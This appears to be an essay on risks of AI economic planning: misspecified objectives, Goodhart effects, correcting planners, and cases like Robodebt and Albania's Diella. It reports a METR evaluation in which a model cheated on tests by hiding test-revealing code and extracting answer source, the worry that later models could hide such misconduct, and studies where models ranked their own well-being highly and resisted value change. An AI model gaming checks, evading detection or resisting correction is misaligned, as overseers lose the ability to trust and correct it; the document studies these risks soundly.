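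Economists have designed schemes that charge people for the effect of their answers on everyone else, which makes honesty each person's best strategy. But these schemes measure preferences by how much people would pay, so a rich angler's wish to save the river would again count for more than a poor fisherman's.

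## What an optimiser does with a goal that is slightly wrong

Suppose that, despite these disagreements, a society adopts an objective that most people accept as roughly right. A stronger optimiser will find plans that score higher on it, but people may be worse off under those plans, because an optimiser will sacrifice anything the objective leaves out if that raises the score.

### The hours nobody counts

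Suppose a town has 100 hours a day to divide between making goods (a hours) and caring for children and the sick (b hours). Its welfare is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The town's statistics record goods but not unpaid care, so its planner maximises a.

| Hours making goods (the planner's score) | Hours of care | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
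| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

If the town starts with 20 hours of production, the planner improves welfare until production reaches 50 hours. Beyond that, every rise in its score makes the town worse off. Going from 50 to 100 hours doubles the score and cuts welfare to 10. A weaker optimiser that got no further than 80 hours would have done much less damage. The good early results would have given the town no reason to expect damage.

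Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of this. They make four assumptions:

- People care about several things, and more of each is better.
- These things compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another.
- Each has a floor, a level below which it cannot fall.
- The planner's objective counts only some of them, and the planner keeps raising its score as far as it can go.

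If such a planner settles on a final plan, everything the objective omits must be at its minimum. If the plan still included an hour of care, for example, the planner could score higher by moving that hour to production, so the plan wouldn't be final.

How much welfare is lost depends on how low the omitted quantity can fall. Care cannot fall below zero, so the town's welfare falls no lower than 10. Suppose instead that a is the town's consumption and b is its savings, with negative savings meaning debt. They still add up to 100, but welfare is now 20√a + b. The best plan is to consume 100 and save nothing, for a welfare of 200. A planner that maximises consumption will borrow. When consumption reaches 400, the town owes 300 and welfare is 100. At 900, the town owes 800 and welfare is −200. If lenders never refuse, welfare falls without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can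 happen with any incomplete objective if two conditions hold. Changing the quantities far enough in any direction must lead to an outcome that is impossible or bad, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough.

The proof shows where optimisation ends but doesn't show how soon it gets there. It also assumes that the things people value always compete, whereas in a real economy more of one can increase another. Healthy workers produce more, so a planner that maximised output would have a reason to look after workers' health, though not the health of people too old to work.

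### Freezing the rest, or changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to make the planner keep everything its objective omits at the current level. If the town spends 30 hours on goods and 50 on care and wastes 20, the planner can put the wasted hours into production and raise welfare from 12.5 to 14.1, but it must leave care at 50 hours. Any rise in its score is then a real gain in welfare. However, somebody has to specify what the planner must hold constant, and the objective was incomplete because nobody had listed everything that matters.

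The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. People check on the planner at regular intervals and can leave its goal alone, replace it or switch the planner off. This guarantees nothing if the planner can destroy a lot of care to make one more shoe before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the planner wastes nothing, giving up hours of care only to put them into production. People should then give it whichever goal currently adds most to welfare for the resources it uses. When the town has 20 hours of production, another hour of production adds about 0.11 to welfare and another hour of care only 0.06, so production is the right goal. At 50 hours of production, another hour of either adds the same amount, so the planner has to stop.

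The remedy works only if the planner moves slowly compared with the people checking it. If it shifts ten hours a month, people who check monthly will stop it after three months, at 50 hours. If they check only once a year, they will find no care left, because the planner will have reached 100 hours in the eighth month. Societies can already change their goals through elections and courts, but seldom that quickly. Some damage also takes time to appear, such as the harm to a child who goes a year without proper care.

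### When an indicator stops working

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in words that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later described four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each of them can affect an economic indicator:

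- **Regressional:** The indicator contains errors. A planner that rewards the ten towns with the fastest measured growth will include some whose statisticians overcounted.
- **Extremal:** The indicator tracks the goal only within the usual range. Longer working hours may raise living standards until people no longer have time to sleep.
- **Causal:** The indicator and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Prosperous towns use more electricity, but leaving the street lights on all day won't make a town prosperous.
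- **Adversarial:** People manipulate the indicator, as Soviet factories did when the plan measured chandeliers by weight.

Regressional errors are often the easiest to deal with, because a planner can mark down unusually high scores. But rare, very large errors are dangerous when the planner compares many options. Suppose the true benefits of different policies range from −10 to 10 coins per person, and one forecast in 10,000 contains a mistake that adds between 1,000 and 100,000 coins. If a planner compares 100 policies, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of the forecasts contains such a mistake. If it compares a million, about 100 forecasts will contain one. The planner will rank those policies above all the others and almost certainly choose the one with the largest mistake. That policy is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random, because the size of the mistake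 is unrelated to the true benefit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses indicators that equal the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, optimising the indicator does little harm. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score can mean a worse result among the highest-scoring options. This is a particular problem for a planner that considers unfamiliar policies, because its forecasts for those are most likely to be badly wrong.

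### A test that a model cheated on

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its experiments were unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure deliberately. Newer models can exploit the tests used to score them.

METR (2026), which tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

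METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

These were programming tasks, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a planning AI would have a similar opportunity to cheat if it could access the software that produced its welfare statistics. METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was open enough for OpenAI to detect. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

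### What language models seem to prefer

No legislature could write an objective that covered every case. If it used a language model as the planner, the model's own leanings might decide the cases the objective left out.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The larger models' choices fitted a single ranking well, and fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one among the housing, health and transport projects. By varying the number of lives in each option, they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' choices weighed more heavily against futures in which their values had changed. As a remedy,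 the researchers retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

Later experiments suggest that such exact exchange rates are unreliable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of their preferences stayed the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that random noise around one ranking cannot explain models' inconsistencies.

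Parson's Mini-Max assistants, which are supposed to tell the planner what each person wants, would have a related problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models give numerical judgments of how much people would value flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could closely reproduce any model's judgments.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also found that models rank outcomes consistently, including policies. But when they told a model that good work would win funding for an outcome it ranked highly, judges preferred the result to its work for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the models do not pursue their stated preferences as hidden goals.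 It is less reassuring about a planner, because a planner sets policy directly when it chooses between two budgets.

### Models on redistribution

Most studies of AI models' economic views find that the models lean left. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to evaluate economic policies. Most put growth, low unemployment and low inequality ahead of low inflation and low public debt. They still strongly preferred low unemployment and low inequality when the questions were about monetary policy, which should concern any central bank that consults a model. The lean can also last through a conversation. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, and no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale over several rounds of role play.

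The evidence from concrete decisions is less consistent. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most models split a sum equally and were more averse to inequality than people usually are, but that hiding the social context made them more selfish. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models dividing goods preferred efficient allocations to equal ones. In one problem, people's most common answer was the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o gave that answer once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

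In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models answered a Swiss political questionnaire and generally agreed most with left-wing parties. On 48 real Swiss referendums, the leading models mostly agreed more with centrist parties. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model from the French company Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the referendums.

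Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. For Spain, the models gave pensions 15.3 percent on average, compared with a real share of at least 40 percent. Of the $390 billion in the prompt, that is about $60 billion instead of at least $156 billion. They gave housing about four times its real share. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the real shares mostly leave out. The models also differed from one another. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 percent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent, so a country's choice of supplier could greatly affect its pensioners.

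### A planner that doubts its goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building AI systems that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. If the planner in the first example assigned a 50 percent chance to care mattering as much as goods, and a 50 percent chance to it not mattering at all, its best plan would be 80 hours of production and 20 of care. Welfare would be 13.4 instead of 10. If it put the chance that care matters at only 10 percent, it would leave about one hour for care, and welfare would be 10.9.

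An uncertain planner also has a reason to let people stop it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) lists the "off-switch game", a model of this idea, among efforts to make AI systems accept being shut down. Suppose a reform has a 60 percent chance of adding 30 to welfare and a 40 percent chance of subtracting 20. Going ahead adds 10 on average. If people always judge the reform correctly and block it when it is bad, asking them first adds 18 on average. But if the planner estimates that people judge wrongly more than about 31 percent of the time, it expects a better result from going ahead without asking.

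At the scale of an economy, this approach needs people who can judge the plans, but they could review only a small fraction of a plan's thousands of tax rates. The planner also needs a rule for what to do when people disagree, and the true goal must be among the possibilities it considers. If its designers never thought to include care, for example, the planner can become certain of the wrong goal no matter how much it learns.

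### Stopping short of the best plan

Another approach is to optimise less. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described "quantilisers", which choose at random from the best-scoring part of a set of ordinary options instead of taking the top one. A planner that chose at random from the top tenth of the million policy forecasts would have 100,000 policies to draw from. About 100 of these would have a forecast with a large mistake, so the planner would pick one of them about once in a thousand times instead of every time.

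This approach needs a large set of policies that are mostly safe. Past budgets might supply one for routine decisions, but not for designing an economy unlike any that has existed. The risks also add up over many decisions. And a planner limited to ordinary policies gives up much of the improvement its supporters hope for.

Hard limits do not require such a set. If the town requires its planner to leave at least 40 hours for care, the planner will choose exactly 40, and welfare will be within 0.1 of the best possible. Even a minimum of 20 hours keeps welfare at 13.4. The town therefore doesn't need to know the ideal amount of care, so limits are the most practical protection against an omission that somebody has already noticed.

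Limits do little to protect the things they don't cover. If the town also values sleep but sets no limit for it, the planner will take the hours from sleep instead. A national planner would need limits on everything important that its objective leaves out, honest measurements of each, and a way to relax the limits when a bad harvest makes it impossible to meet them all. If the planner could relax the limits itself, they would offer little protection.

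## Who could correct the planner

People outside the planner therefore have to set its limits and be able to change them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that people should worry less about who should rule than about how to limit the damage bad rulers do and remove them peacefully. On this view, elections, courts and newspapers matter more for helping a society notice and replace bad goals than for choosing good ones.

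Suppose Max, Parson's imaginary planner, doubles the tax on felt, and a hatter thinks this is a mistake. She needs to be able to find out why Max raised the tax and challenge the decision. If Max followed its goal correctly but the goal is bad, voters need to be able to change the goal or, as a last resort, switch Max off.

Telling the hatter that the tax on felt raises the welfare score would not explain it, because that reason could apply to every tax an optimiser sets. She needs to know what harm the planner attributes to felt, how large it estimates the harm to be, and what evidence would lower the tax. Parson wants people to have explanations, independent review, and correction or compensation where a reviewer finds it justified. This could work well for factual mistakes, such as a record that puts a dry field beside the river. It would work less well if the tax on felt depended on thousands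 of other taxes, because a judge could not tell what changing it alone would do.

Changing the planner's goal looks easy if a legislature only has to amend four numbers. Switching the planner off looks harder, because something has to replace it. After ten years, many of the officials who used to set taxes will have retired, and firms will have built factories that are profitable only at the planner's prices.

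### A different price for every person

Max could set one adjustment for a class of similar transactions, or a separate one for each transaction. Separate adjustments would let it charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more. They would also end what Parson calls the "liberating anonymity" of markets, where a baker usually charges a heretic the same as everyone else, often without knowing the heretic's beliefs.

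In Parson's example of how this could go wrong, Max could reasonably start by taxing firms whose bad managers make workers miserable, since prices leave that misery out. But people also harm others outside work, for instance by being unpleasant, and Parson imagines a planner moving on to tax people who are grumpy, belong to an unpopular religion or look strange. If the objective counts every preference, even the prude who hates his neighbour's novel is suffering from an externality.

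Max could penalise a critic of the government without banning anything, by making her pay 30 coins for a coat that costs everyone else 20, and doing the same with her bread and train fare. Parson calls this "individualized tyranny". He adds that markets already penalise people for irrelevant things, and that Max could reduce these penalties as well as increase them.

If the planner overcharged a critic, she might never find out, because when everybody pays a different price she has no ordinary price to compare hers with. A law could require the same tax rate for everyone making the same kind of transaction. Parson expects this to work almost as well as individual rates when the goods come from similar factories. It would work less well for fertiliser, where the harm depends on the farm, though the rate could depend on the land instead of the farmer. Even then, a planner could target a religious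 minority by raising taxes in the district where most of its members live.

### Whether the state still needs its citizens

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who argued that AI strengthens the case for central ownership, warn that centralising economic power can centralise political power too. Their paper suggests one way this could happen, since a headquarters can cut a café off from the whole network, while the café can withhold only its own participation. They count this as an advantage because it helps headquarters enforce contracts. The same power would be dangerous if the headquarters were a government and the café's owner supported the opposition. They also expect centralisation to weaken people's incentives to acquire skills, which could leave fewer people able to judge what the centre was doing.

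Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any tyrant or rebellious AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. A general strike would ruin a government that gets 90% of its revenue from people's wages, but the government could ignore the strike if machines later did most of the work and provided 90% of its revenue. Each decision to replace a worker with a machine may be sensible, and people may keep the vote throughout, but they would have less to bargain with if the government stopped listening.

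Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since many of their governments depend little on taxpayers and largely ignore them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. This suggests that political safeguards are more likely to last if they exist before the revenue arrives.

In the online discussion of the paper, critics argued that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and could ask how to prevent it. Kulveit replied in a follow-up essay that this leaves the hardest part of the problem to future AI systems. The critics have a point if the warning comes early, while people can still strike or vote in a government that will act on it. Once the state no longer needs its citizens, an accurate warning gives them no additional power.

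### Debts that people did not owe

No government has yet had to correct a planning AI. The nearest cases are automated systems for handling benefits and public contracts, and they show how officials respond when a system is wrong.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

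Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would spread her $13,000 income evenly over the year, as if she had earned $500 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She would then get a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to, and would have to find old payslips to show that she didn't owe the money. Officials had previously started about 20,000 such reviews a year, but by the end of 2016 the system was starting about 20,000 a week.

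The victims noticed the mistake almost immediately. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard their appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other victims could not easily use them. The government gave in only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took it to the Federal Court with help from legal aid lawyers. The court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a new law.

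Robodebt calculated debts using simple division rather than AI, so people could work out what it had done. Many did, but stopping it still took more than three years. A planner whose errors were harder to explain could keep making them for longer.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Amnesty International found that the officials received no explanation of why the program had selected each application.

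The program did only part of the damage, because the authority also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for even a small mistake. A mother who had failed to pay €200 of her share of the fees could have to repay €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so for years parents who appealed usually lost.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childcare agency, pursued the case for years. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and two journalists and two members of parliament uncovered much of the rest of the affair. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each. But the prime minister's party came first again in the March 2021 election, and he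 stayed in office.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for Diella, and Kayser-Bril wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that it was not really part of the government. This is better for accountability than the publicity suggested, because voters can remove Rama.

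Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot" and that nobody outside knew what data it relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it. The government reports more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. These figures reflect heavy use as a help desk rather than work judging tenders.

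Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports. The 19 suspect tenders are worth about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They do not include the contracts for Diella, and no court has convicted anyone. But even an incorruptible program would be of little use if corrupt officials chose its data and instructions.

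On 17 November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which he said would soon join Diella in procurement. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. If he keeps that promise, it will be a more useful protection than the claim that software cannot take bribes. Robson and Tosi warn in *AI and Political Economy* that people who promote AI planning often do so in their own interests. Diella brought Rama's government worldwide attention before there was any evidence that the system had awarded a contract, though this does not prove that he promoted it out of self-interest.

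In Australia and the Netherlands, and in the Albanian investigation, the people who exposed the problem did not depend on the agency responsible. A planner that set newspapers' costs and lawyers' taxes would have influence over such people.

### Goals that expire, and people chosen by lot

A legislature could write the planner's goal into a law that expires every four years unless legislators vote to renew it. This would help correct mistakes that appear slowly, and nobody would have to build a majority to repeal the law.

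But the vote may become a formality. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date of 2005, then kept extending some of them until 2020. A country that could no longer set taxes without its planner would have even less choice about renewing it. The law could name a fallback, such as the last tax code that people wrote, but the government would have to keep enough staff to run it. Frequent expiry also makes the planner's promises harder to believe. Someone deciding whether to build a cleaner dye works that will last 30 years needs to expect the tax on dirty ones to last more than four years.

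Parson suggests that juries of randomly selected citizens could set his four numbers. Cockshott and Cottrell went further, proposing that councils chosen by lot, as in ancient Athens, supervise public bodies in place of elected politicians. Benanav's investment boards would be elected. People chosen by lot don't have to fund campaigns or defend seats, and they may know things politicians don't. For example, Robodebt's victims were about 2 percent of Australian adults, so a random assembly of 100 would have had an 87 percent chance of including at least one.

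Voters cannot dismiss a citizens' assembly that decides badly, but Ireland puts constitutional changes to a referendum, so voters there can reject what an assembly proposes. In 2018 two-thirds of voters backed legalising abortion, as an assembly had recommended. In 2024 they rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly, though the government had changed the wording. Assembly members also depend heavily on whoever explains the options, so a planner that prepared their briefings would have a lot of influence over its own goal.

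### Rival planners and advice

Several planners could compete, perhaps one in each region, so voters could compare their results. Parson also describes a "Capital Max" that would only allocate investment and could operate alongside private capital markets. If it invested badly, firms could still raise money elsewhere.

Rivals are less useful if they make the same mistakes. For example, the four language models that divided Spain's social budget all gave pensions a much smaller share than Spain does, so comparing the models with each other would not have revealed the discrepancy. Robson and Tosi also cite research in which AI traders colluded in simulated stock markets. Regional planners would undermine each other if hatters could avoid one region's felt tax by buying felt in the next. Parson suggests border taxes to prevent this, but they would make it harder for people to escape a bad planner.

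A government could avoid many of these problems by letting the AI only recommend policies, as long as ministers scrutinised its recommendations. Experience in Poland suggests that they might not. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They were busy, and overruling it meant extra work and a risk of blame. A minister could ask for a few broad options instead of approving thousands of tax rates, and publish her reasons for choosing one, but the AI would then have decided which options she saw.

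### Present institutions are hard to correct too

Supporters of a planning AI can fairly answer that markets and governments are also slow to correct mistakes. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but American petrol stations could legally sell leaded petrol for cars until 1996. Human judges upheld the Dutch repayments for years. An AI that kept complete records could be easier to correct in some ways. Once a court had rejected a rule, the AI could recalculate every past decision that used it and, by the next morning, list everyone owed a refund.

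That would be a real improvement, but somebody would first have to discover the mistake and have the power to order the recalculation. Mistakes are also easier to spot when not everyone makes them at once. If one town taxes felt too heavily, its hatters can point to the next town, where a lower tax has made hats cheaper and done no harm. If one planner sets the tax for the whole country, the hatters have no such comparison and must argue from the planner's own estimate of what a lower tax would do.
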